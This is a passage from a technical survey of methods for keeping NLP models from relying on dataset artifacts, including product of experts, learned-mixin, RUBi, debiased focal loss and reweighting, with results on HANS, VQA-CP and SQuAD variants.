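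The softplus function keeps g positive. If g were −1, the combination would divide by the bias-only model's probabilities, and the main model would have to compensate by following the artifact more strongly than it does after ordinary training.

A second difficulty is that the cross-entropy loss does not determine how large g should be. Take the earlier example of a hypothesis with "not", where the bias-only model gave contradiction 0.90. The two models together can match the true probabilities with any weight:

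| Weight g | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Each row gives the main model's own probabilities, and all three rows have the same loss. Only the middle row gives the probabilities based on the remaining content. In the first row, the main model has learned the artifact and does not use the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues found that training sometimes ends this way, with g close to zero.

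To prevent this, they added a penalty to the loss and called the result learned-mixin +H:

R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b))

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the entropy is 1.10 when g is 0, 0.39 when g is 1 and 0.04 when g is 2. The penalty therefore pushes g upward, even past 1. If λ is too large, the main model can end up anticorrelated with the artifact again, as in the last row. Suitable values of λ ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets. Clark and colleagues chose them using the test sets, which probably overstates this variant's performance.

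### Three artifacts planted in MNLI

The experiment with the two tokens was one of three, each with a different planted artifact:

- Indicator: the start token names the correct label 80% of the time.
- Excluder: the start token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels.
- Dependent: the end token reveals whether the start token is reliable, as described above.

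The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM. The in-distribution test set had the tokens planted as in the training data, and the out-of-distribution test set had them randomized. Besides the product and learned-mixin, Clark and colleagues tried a simple form of example reweighting that multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. For an upper bound, they trained a model on data with randomized tokens. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy first and in-distribution accuracy second, in percent.

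| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Randomized tokens | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

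A model that ignores the planted tokens would score about the same on both tests, so the gap between a model's two scores shows how much it still relies on those tokens. On Indicator, every method recovers most of the lost accuracy. The entropy penalty barely changes out-of-distribution accuracy there, but it reduces the gap from 5 points to less than 1.

Reweighting fails on Excluder because nearly all the weights are the same. The bias-only model gives 0.03 to the label the token names and about 0.485 to each of the others. In 97% of the examples, one of those other labels is correct, and the weight is about 0.52. The remaining 3% get a weight of 0.97, which raises their share of the total weight only to about 5.5%, so the token still rules out a label almost as well as before. The product does not have this problem because it uses the bias-only model's probabilities for all three labels,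 and dividing by them restores the balance. Clark and colleagues see this as a general weakness of reweighting, which needs at least a few examples without the artifact to give more weight to.

On Dependent, the product leaves a gap of 13 points, as expected if the main model still follows the start token on pairs ending in "0". Learned-mixin reduces the gap to 2 points and raises out-of-distribution accuracy by almost 4 points. As intended, the weight g was lower on pairs with a random start token, averaging 0.00 there and 1.91 on the others. A value above 1 makes sense for the others because the start token names the right label 90% of the time, but the bias-only model gives the named label a probability of only 79%. On pairs with a random start token, the main model gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the correct 33%. The penalty made little difference because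 g had not collapsed.

### Questions about images

Clark and colleagues also tested the methods on naturally occurring artifacts. The table gives the results for three question-answering datasets. The HANS results follow separately because the methods ranked differently there.

| Test data | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin +H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.18 | 40.06 | 39.93 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
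| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
| SQuAD, in-distribution | 80.61 | 80.59 | 78.63 | 80.39 | 75.94 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.23 | 40.14 | 44.42 | 41.15 | 47.77 |
| Same, in-distribution | 59.27 | 59.18 | 60.02 | 61.64 | 57.74 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.69 | 39.96 | 40.58 | 41.31 | 44.37 |
| Same, in-distribution | 55.26 | 55.38 | 55.20 | 56.08 | 54.83 |

VQA-CP v2 tests visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Models often answer from the question alone, for example by answering "2" to any question that starts with "How many". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) built the dataset by grouping the questions in an existing one, VQA v2, by their opening words and answer, then putting each group entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. An answer that is common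 for a type of question in training is therefore rare for that type in testing. One widely used model scored 52.02% on VQA v2 and 24.96% on VQA-CP v2.

The bias-only model of Clark and colleagues received only the question's type, one of 65, such as "What color is". The plain product and reweighting gained less than 1 point, while learned-mixin gained 9.5 points and the penalty added another 3.4. Two earlier adversarial methods had reached 41.17% and 42.33%.

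The learned weight g tended to be higher when the bias-only model was more likely to be right. Across the test data, g had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy. For example, the bias-only model's first choice for "How many" questions is "2". g was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17.

Clark and colleagues gave no in-distribution score for this task. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) lists results on VQA v2, where training and test data have similar answers: 63.48% with ordinary training, 63.26% with learned-mixin and 56.35% with the penalty. On yes/no questions, the penalty lowered accuracy from 81.16% to 65.06%. The paper attributes this to the penalty making the model over-correct, which fits the example above with a weight of 2. The size of the overall drop may depend on the main model,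 though. *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports the same 7.13-point drop with the older main model but only 1.52 points with a stronger one.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, later held out part of the VQA-CP training data as an in-distribution test. Their main model was LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and captions. With ordinary training, it scored 76.95% on the held-out data and 57.65% out of distribution. Training it with a bias-only model changed the scores to 70.78% and 70.32%, which nearly closed the gap but lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 6 points.

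Higher accuracy on VQA-CP is weak evidence that a model has learned to use the image. In *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a main model that received the image but not the question, so it could not learn associations between the two. Learned-mixin with the penalty still raised the model's accuracy on VQA-CP from 33.18% to 43.68%, but lowered it on VQA v2 from 45.67% to 27.18%. Han and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from penalizing the most common training answers, which helps on VQA-CP because those answers are rare in its test data.

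Learned-mixin's scores also depend on the choice of bias-only model. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), learned-mixin with the penalty scored 52.01% on VQA-CP when the bias-only model saw the question type, 47.12% when it used the language branch and 40.69% when it used the visual branch. The corresponding scores on VQA v2 were 56.35%, 62.95% and 64.51%. The bias-only model built on question type, the feature Agrawal and colleagues used to divide the data, gave the highest score on VQA-CP and the lowest on VQA v2.

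### Questions about a passage

In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. The artifact is that the answer tends to be near words that also occur in the question. Adversarial SQuAD exploits this by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles the question and contains a plausible wrong answer. The table reports F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the selected words and the correct answer.

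For the bias-only model, Clark and colleagues scored each sentence of the passage by how many words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight, and assigned that score to every word in the sentence. They left out pronouns and numbers because the added sentences never share these with the question. This choice fits the bias-only model to the test set, and it improved the scores. Learned-mixin with the penalty scored 51.84 on Adversarial SQuAD and 75.94 on ordinary SQuAD, compared with 48.30 and 74.14 when pronouns and numbers were included.

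Learned-mixin without the penalty did no better than ordinary training, because g collapsed to an average of 0.13. With the penalty, g averaged 5.16. Such a large value is possible because the bias-only model can identify a sentence but not the words within it, so multiplying its scores by g does little harm. The 9.3-point gain on Adversarial SQuAD came with a 4.7-point loss on ordinary SQuAD, where word overlap helps to find the answer.

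Clark and colleagues built TriviaQA-CP from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with passages that contain the answers. In one version, they removed all questions about locations from the training data and tested only on those questions. In the other, they did the same with questions about people. A model trained on the first version can learn that the name of a place is never the answer. The bias-only model saw only the output of a program that tags names in the passage as people, locations and so on. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a correct answer.

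The training data contains practically no counterexamples to this artifact, but the main model can still learn because the tags only rule out some candidates. Training failed for He and colleagues when a planted label was always correct, because that label gave the answer away. Here the main model still has to choose among the remaining names, so it gets a useful gradient. It gets little training signal to avoid places, since the bias-only model already gives them a low probability. In this respect TriviaQA-CP resembles Excluder, and reweighting did not help here either.

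With the penalty, learned-mixin gained 6.5 points on locations and lost 1.5 in distribution. On people, it gained 4.7 points and lost 0.4 in distribution. Clark and colleagues suggest that the gain on people is smaller because the main model has trouble telling people from organizations and groups, so it never learns a strong preference against people. On locations, g again collapsed without the penalty, averaging 0.25 compared with 5.01 with it.

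In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured reliance on SQuAD artifacts separately from accuracy on other datasets. They trained BERT with learned-mixin and the penalty against one artifact at a time, such as the length of the answer or its distance from words in the question. To measure reliance, they split the SQuAD evaluation questions according to the artifact and compared accuracy on the two parts. Of the three methods they tried, learned-mixin reduced reliance the most on average. But its F1 score on three other question-answering datasets fell by an average of 5.31 points, and by as much as 21.4 on one of them. Models trained on those other datasets relied on many of the same artifacts, so Mikula and colleagues suspect that the datasets share them. If so, a model that stops using an artifact can lose accuracy on new data too.

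They also found the method difficult to set up. The best penalty strength was 0.4, compared with the 2.0 that Clark and colleagues had used for Adversarial SQuAD, and training took about 3.5 times as long as usual to converge. The bias-only model also must not be too capable. In their 2020 paper, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer replaced the hand-built bias-only model with a smaller general-purpose network. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because the smaller network had learned valid ways of solving the task and the main model then avoided them.

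### HANS, where reweighting did best

For HANS, the bias-only model was a linear classifier with five features. Three describe word overlap: whether the premise contains all the hypothesis words, whether it contains them as an unbroken run, and what percentage of them it contains. The other two measure how similar the remaining words are in meaning. The main model was BERT, trained on MNLI. The table gives accuracy averaged over eight runs. The columns for the two kinds of pair also average over the three parts of HANS.

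| Training | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, all | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.2 | 84.0 |

Plain reweighting, which Clark and colleagues included only as a baseline, beat all three of their own methods. They suspect that the more complicated methods add to BERT's instability on HANS, where results vary a lot from run to run. The standard deviation was about 3.5 points for both reweighting and the product, so chance could explain the 1.3-point difference between them. It less easily explains the 5.2-point difference between reweighting and learned-mixin.

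Reweighting and the product greatly improve BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs but greatly reduce it on entailment pairs. With the product, accuracy on entailment pairs in the lexical-overlap part falls from 96.3% to 53.7%, close to chance. Learned-mixin keeps nearly all of BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs but barely changes it on non-entailment pairs, perhaps because g collapsed here as well. None of the methods loses more than 1.3 points on MNLI, so in-distribution accuracy hardly distinguishes them.

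The product does not always reduce accuracy on entailment pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.41% to 63.84% with little loss on those pairs. Results were still unstable. Accuracy on non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap averaged 54% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

When the main model was the recurrent network from the planted-artifact experiments, no method helped much. Its accuracy on HANS was 50.58% with ordinary training and 53.69% with the best method, the product. This agrees with the earlier results of He and colleagues, in which only the pretrained BERT improved much on HANS.

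Learned-mixin works better against word overlap in paraphrase detection. *DBR* (2025) reports that the method raises BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33.5% to 56.8% but lowers its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs from 91.0% to 86.6%. Reweighting does about as well there too, with 57.4% on PAWS and 85.2% on Quora.

### RUBi: masking the main model's scores

A few months before learned-mixin, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, had proposed another way to combine the two models, also for visual question answering. Their bias-only model reads the question without the image. A sigmoid function turns its output into a mask, which has a number m(k) between 0 and 1 for each possible answer k. During training, they multiply the main model's logits by the mask before computing the loss:

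q = softmax(m(k) z(k))

They train both models together and discard the question-only part afterwards.

For example, most bananas in the training images are yellow, so for the question "What color is the banana?" the mask is high for "yellow" and low for other colors. If the banana is yellow and the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8, the mask raises this to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. Training therefore gives less weight to examples that follow the artifact and more to exceptions.

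RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' main model from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP v2, but lowered it from 63.10% to 61.16% on VQA v2. With the kind of main model that Clark and colleagues used, RUBi reached 44.23% on VQA-CP v2, which is lower than learned-mixin's accuracy.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied RUBi to text and found almost no benefit. The table compares RUBi with their version of the product, with BERT as the main model.

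| Challenge set | Ordinary | RUBi | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.88 | 61.76 | 66.31 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.49 | 57.60 | 66.25 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.53 | 80.62 | 82.15 |
| MNLI-hard (mismatched) | 77.55 | 78.63 | 79.23 |

The gradient suggests a reason. For a fixed mask, it is

∂L/∂z(k) = m(k) (q(k) − t(k))

At the start of training, the main model's logits are all close to zero, and multiplying them by a mask keeps them there, so the combined prediction is nearly uniform however confident the bias-only model is. For a contradiction with "not" in the hypothesis and a mask value of 0.9 for contradiction, the gradient on the contradiction logit is 0.9 × (0.33 − 1) = −0.60, almost as large as the −0.67 of ordinary training. With the product, it is only −0.10. The mask therefore does little to stop the main model from learning the artifact early on, and reduces the gradient only once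 the main model already favors the right label.

This does not explain why RUBi helps on VQA-CP. When Cadene and colleagues added the bias-only model's output to the main model's logits, which is close to what the product does, accuracy on VQA-CP fell by more than 7 points. Clark and colleagues gained less than 1 point there with the product. The mask therefore works better than the product on VQA-CP but worse on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric.

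## 2019 to 2020: example reweighting and debiased focal loss

Example reweighting gives less weight in training to examples whose correct label can be predicted from the artifact alone. Clark and colleagues used it only as a baseline, but it gave them their best result on HANS. Two other groups proposed weighting examples as their main method, one for fact verification and the other for several tasks.

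### Weights from phrase counts

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster and colleagues computed weights for FEVER without a bias-only model, using only counts of the phrases in the claims. Of the training claims with "did not", 83% are labeled "refutes", 11% "supports" and 6% "not enough info". The weights are meant to even out these shares for every phrase.

Each training example i gets a weight 1 + α(i), where α(i) is positive. For a phrase j and a label c, the weighted share is

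s(j, c) = [sum of 1 + α(i) over claims with phrase j and label c] / [sum of 1 + α(i) over all claims with phrase j]

A phrase gives nothing away if its three shares are 1/3 each. Schuster and colleagues therefore looked for the values of α that minimize

Σⱼ max_c s(j, c) + λ‖α‖

The first term sums each phrase's largest label share, which cannot be less than 1/3. The second keeps the weights from growing too large. A claim usually contains many phrases, so changing its weight to balance one phrase also shifts the others, and the optimization must trade off balance among them. The optimization runs once, before training, and the main model then trains on the weighted losses.

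The compromise works well for the phrases themselves. The share of "refutes" among claims with "did not" falls from 83% to 35%, and in the paper's slides, the other two labels have shares of 29% and 36%. If the "refutes" claims kept a weight of about 1, the "supports" claims with this phrase would need an average weight of about 6 and the "not enough info" claims about 14. For the ten phrases most typical of "refutes", which include "yet to" and "failed to", that label's share was 50% to 90% before weighting and 30% to 35% afterwards.

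The effect on accuracy is much smaller. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the pairs written for FEVER-Symmetric but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's ordinary development data. ESIM gained about as much (55.9% to 59.3%) and lost more (80.8% to 76.0%). When Schuster, Shah and colleagues later repeated the BERT experiment with five random seeds, it gained 4.2 points with no loss. The gain may be modest because the weights balance each phrase separately, so a model can still learn from combinations of phrases.

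### Weights from a bias-only model

A claim-only or hypothesis-only model can pick up such combinations. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took Clark and colleagues' weight, one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, added an exponent γ and called the result debiased focal loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1 − bᵢ(yᵢ))^γ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the main model's probability for the correct label of example i. The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but without it training would lower the correct label's probability. The name comes from focal loss, an object detection method that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. The debiased version uses the bias-only model's probability instead of the main model's to set the weight, so an example gets less weight only if the artifact makes it easy.

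Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default. If the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.90, the example's weight is 0.10 at γ = 1 and 0.01 at γ = 2. If the probability is 0.05, the weights are 0.95 and 0.90, so the example counts almost fully at both settings.

### How a weight differs from a product

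The gradient of debiased focal loss on the main model's logits is the ordinary gradient times the weight:

∂L/∂z(k) = (1 − b(y))^γ (p(k) − t(k))

The table compares two weights with the product of experts at the start of training, using the earlier hypothesis that contains "not". Ordinary training would give a gradient of −0.67 on the correct logit and 0.33 on each of the others.

| Correct label | Training | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
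|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | γ = 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| Contradiction | γ = 2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.007 |
| Contradiction | product | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.100 |
| Entailment | γ = 1 | −0.633 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Entailment | γ = 2 | −0.602 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Entailment | product | −0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |

When the correct label is contradiction, all three methods shrink the gradient and differ only in how much. When the correct label is entailment, a training step with a weight still lowers the neutral and contradiction logits equally, because the weight scales the whole gradient and depends only on the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. With the product, nearly all of the decrease is in the logit for contradiction, the wrong answer that "not" suggests.

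Reweighting can therefore cancel an artifact only if it gives the examples the right relative weights. Of 100 pairs with this kind of hypothesis, 90 are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral. At γ = 1, the contradictions have a total weight of 9 and the others 9.5, so contradiction is still the best guess for "not", at 49%. At γ = 2, the totals are 0.9 and 9.0, so contradictions have only 9% of the weight and "not" becomes evidence against contradiction. Deleting all the easy examples causes a stronger form of this reversal, and the method gets closer to deletion as γ increases.

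The same comparison works for the model that training converges to. A weighted cross-entropy is lowest when the main model's probabilities are proportional to the weight times the true probabilities:

p*(y | x) ∝ (1 − b(y))^γ P(y | x)

Dividing by b(y), as the product does, recovered the probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 in the earlier example. For the same example, debiased focal loss gives 0.51, 0.17 and 0.32 at γ = 1, and 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05 at γ = 2. A γ of about 1.3 would balance the 100 pairs, but the right value depends on the artifact. The right value would be about 4.4 for the planted Excluder artifact, on which reweighting with γ = 1 failed.

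Weighting every example by 1/b(y) would give the same optimum as the product for any artifact. But each of the five entailments would then count 18 times as much as a contradiction, so a few mislabeled or unusual pairs could dominate training. Debiased focal loss avoids this because its weights never exceed 1, though its correction is inexact.

### Results on the challenge sets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared debiased focal loss with their version of the product. For the wording artifacts, the bias-only model's input was only the claim or the hypothesis. For HANS, the input was much the same overlap features as in Clark and colleagues' experiment. It also included whether the hypothesis is a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree and how similar the two sentences' words are, as measured with BERT. Each cell in the table gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the challenge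 set.

| Challenge set, main model | Ordinary | Product | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT | 84.51 / 61.88 | 84.19 / 66.31 | 83.95 / 69.26 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, BERT | 85.99 / 56.49 | 86.46 / 66.25 | 83.07 / 64.02 |
| SNLI-hard, BERT | 90.53 / 80.53 | 90.11 / 82.15 | 89.57 / 83.01 |
| SNLI-hard, InferSent | 84.24 / 68.91 | 80.35 / 73.69 | 73.54 / 73.05 |
| MNLI-hard (mismatched), BERT | 84.53 / 77.55 | 84.85 / 79.23 | 84.85 / 78.92 |
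| MNLI-hard (mismatched), InferSent | 69.99 / 56.53 | 65.85 / 59.14 | 61.12 / 59.05 |

With BERT, debiased focal loss does better than product of experts on HANS and SNLI-hard, but worse on FEVER-Symmetric and MNLI-hard. On FEVER, both methods gain more than twice as much as Schuster and colleagues' phrase weights did. This is consistent with a claim-only model capturing more of the artifact than separate phrases do.

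Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether the same examples are hard for the main model and the bias-only model, by measuring the correlation between the two models' losses on each example. Both methods lower this correlation. The product of experts lowers it more on MNLI and debiased focal loss lowers it more on HANS, which matches the order of their accuracies.

The HANS total of 69.26% is almost the same as the 69.19% that Clark and colleagues got with γ = 1. But averaged over the three parts of HANS, debiased focal loss scored 90.0% on entailment pairs and 48.5% on non-entailment pairs, while Clark and colleagues got 77.7% and 60.6%. A higher γ ought to push BERT further away from answering "entailment", so the difference probably comes from the bias-only models, which used partly different features, or from the way Clark and colleagues balanced the classes. The product scored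 96.0% and 36.6%, so BERT still favored "entailment" with both methods.

Tuning γ to 3 raised the result on HANS to 71.95% and lowered accuracy on MNLI to 82.76%. HANS has no separate development set, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the test results to choose among five values of γ, as Clark and colleagues had done with their penalty. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran this search to make the comparison fair, and treat γ = 2 as their main result. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022), which tests the original focal loss on the same task, also selects its models on HANS.

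### The cost for a weaker model

Debiased focal loss raised the accuracy of InferSent, the older network without BERT's pretraining, by 4.1 points to 73.05% on SNLI-hard, but lowered it by 10.7 points to 73.54% on ordinary SNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier that defines SNLI-hard gets about two thirds of SNLI right. This implies that InferSent's accuracy on those easier pairs fell from about 92% to 74%, while BERT's fell from about 95% to 93%.

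The easier pairs have small weights, so the main model learns little from them directly. BERT can apparently make up for this with what it learned in pretraining, while InferSent has to learn nearly everything about comparing sentences from SNLI. The product hurt InferSent less, with a loss of 3.9 points on SNLI and a slightly larger gain on SNLI-hard. One likely reason is that the product reduces the gradients from easy pairs less. In the example with "not", its gradient on a contradiction is 15 times as large as with γ = 2.

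Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained InferSent with different values of γ. As γ increases, accuracy on SNLI falls, while accuracy on SNLI-hard rises over a wide range of γ. The exponent lets a user choose how much in-distribution accuracy to give up, but there is no obvious way to choose γ without data from outside the training distribution.

### Two artifacts at once

MNLI has at least two artifacts, the wording of the hypothesis and word overlap. Training against a hypothesis-only model did not help BERT on HANS, and training against the overlap-based model raised its accuracy on MNLI-hard by less than half a point. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore trained BERT against both bias-only models together. They kept the bias-only models separate because a single classifier with all the features could also learn relations between those features.

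The joint product multiplies the main model's predictions by those of both bias-only models. For joint debiased focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues average the two bias-only models' logits and compute the weight from the result. When only one artifact is present, the hypothesis-only model might give contradiction a probability of 0.90 while the overlap-based model is uniform. The product still uses 0.90, but averaging the logits reduces it to 0.68, which raises the weight at γ = 2 from 0.01 to 0.10. Averaging works better when both models respond to the same cue, because two predictions of 0.90 average to 0.90, while multiplying them gives 0.99 and corrects for the cue twice.

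Both rules improved accuracy on both challenge sets. The joint product reached 78.61% on MNLI-hard and 68.04% on HANS, and joint debiased focal loss reached 78.36% and 69.10%, compared with 77.55% and 61.88% for ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training. On each challenge set, the joint models came close to the models trained against that artifact alone, and the joint product did slightly better on HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected a small loss because the same training examples now had to counter both artifacts.

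### From SNLI to twelve other datasets

As a broader test than the challenge sets, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and evaluated it on twelve other test sets without further training. Two of these are the halves of MNLI. The others include SciTail, which comes from science questions; a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns; and Quora Question Pairs, where they counted duplicates as entailment.

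Both methods beat ordinary training on all ten datasets other than MNLI. Debiased focal loss gained 0.7 to 1.7 points and the product gained 0.2 to 3.8, with the largest gain on SciTail (67.64% to 71.40%). On MNLI, neither method helped, and the product lost 0.5 to 0.8 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected no gain there because MNLI's artifacts resemble SNLI's, so using them still helps a model.

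The gains are small, and the tuning procedure favors the new methods. For each target dataset, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used that dataset's development data to choose among seven values of γ, or of a similar setting that controls the strength of the product. Ordinary training has no such setting. Choosing the best of several models can produce a gain of a few tenths of a point by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 3.8-point gain on SciTail. With InferSent, debiased focal loss beat ordinary training on 10 of the 12 datasets, and the product did so on 9. Their average relative improvements were 2.6% and 3.4%, respectively, while the earlier adversarial methods of Belinkov and colleagues, as reimplemented for the comparison, lost 2.4%.

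### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues find it more convenient to train the two models together than to train the bias-only model first. Their bias-only model can be a small classifier on top of the main model's sentence encoder, so it adds little computation.

The bias-only model shares an encoder with the main model and is trained to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. If its gradient reached the encoder, training would make words that give away the label easier to detect in the encoding, which the main model also uses. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore stop this gradient at the shared parameters, so that it updates only the small classifier. Belinkov and colleagues had reversed the gradient at this point to erase the artifact from the encoding. When the gradient is stopped instead, the encoding can keep whatever the main task needs.

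The main model's loss must not update the bias-only model. Debiased focal loss gives an example a small weight when b(y), the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, is high. If the loss updated both models, training could reduce it by making the bias-only model confident about every correct label, without the main model learning anything.

With joint training, the weights also change over time. A bias-only model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of about 1/3, so at first every example has the same weight and nothing counteracts the artifact. This seems to do little harm on HANS, where the product of experts scored 66.31% with joint training and 67.9% in Clark and colleagues' two-stage version, which used partly different bias-only features.

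### Weights that lose their effect

Importance weighting is an old statistical technique that weights examples to make a training set resemble a different population. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that it can stop working in neural networks large enough to fit every training example. They trained a network to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights.

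Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of loss weights fade with BERT on a paraphrase dataset, though this took more than 100 epochs for the most extreme weights, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect that weighting the loss did not undo. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed that the effect of the weights fades, but found that L2 regularization helped only when the training data was balanced.

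Weights matter when a model has to accept some errors, because they determine which errors cost most. A model that fits every example has no such choice to make. The cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, however, so training continues to increase the margins, meaning the amounts by which the correct logits exceed the others. For an example with a large margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

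w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as a fixed change in the margin. A weight of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the margin, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and very little when they are in the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier trained on separable data converges to the boundary with the largest margin, whatever the weights are. Convergence is very slow, at a rate of 1/log t after t training steps, and the weights affect its speed. If the data are not separable, the weights also affect the final solution.

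Joint training with changing example weights has the same problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved similar results for linear models and very wide networks when the example weights vary during training, as long as they settle at values above zero. The paper also found that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

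The product of experts probably has the same limit. It adds log b(k) to the main model's logits, and Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, showed for linear models that fixed additions to the logits lose their effect, as weights do. Multiplying the logits by a different factor for each class has a lasting effect. Their theorem covers only additions that depend on the class alone. The bias-only model's additions vary between examples, but they also stay fixed while the margins grow.

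The length of training is the relevant factor in the experiments with bias-only models. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, far fewer than the 100 after which Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of the example weights fade. Karimi Mahabadi's group also trained InferSent for 20 epochs without early stopping, and the large changes in its accuracy show that the weights were still having an effect. Much longer training could undo the gains.

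*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) argues that the loss function causes the problem, not the size of the network. The paper replaces the exponential tail of the cross-entropy with a polynomial one, so that the loss at a large margin falls like 1/m^α for a positive constant α. Multiplying this loss by a weight w is equivalent to dividing the margin by w^(1/α), which changes the margin by the same proportion however large it grows. On two image datasets, the weighted version of this loss was up to 9% more accurate than weighted cross-entropy.

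Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, instead explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, and began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70. In a simplified model with squared loss, they show that the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it is represented in the labels, and that suitable weights make these times roughly equal. The simplified model reaches the same final solution with or without weights, so the weights help only until the unweighted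 version catches up.

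## 2020: confidence regularization, which keeps every example in training

The product of experts, learned-mixin and example reweighting all weaken the training signal from examples that the bias-only model can solve. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) argue that this loss of useful training data, which Clark and colleagues had already pointed out, causes the drop in in-distribution accuracy. They found that a BERT model trained on MNLI with a product of experts against word overlap lost most of its accuracy on the examples the bias-only model could solve. Restoring the bias-only model at test time recovered the accuracy but also brought back the failure on HANS.

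They also object to how researchers interpret gains on a challenge set. HANS covers a few kinds of sentence pair, while MNLI's ordinary test data is much more varied. A model that improves on HANS but gets worse on MNLI may only have acquired a different bias. Utama and colleagues think a model that has improved for the right reasons should still correctly label every example the ordinary model did, even those with artifacts. This standard is demanding because the ordinary model gets some examples right only by relying on the artifact.

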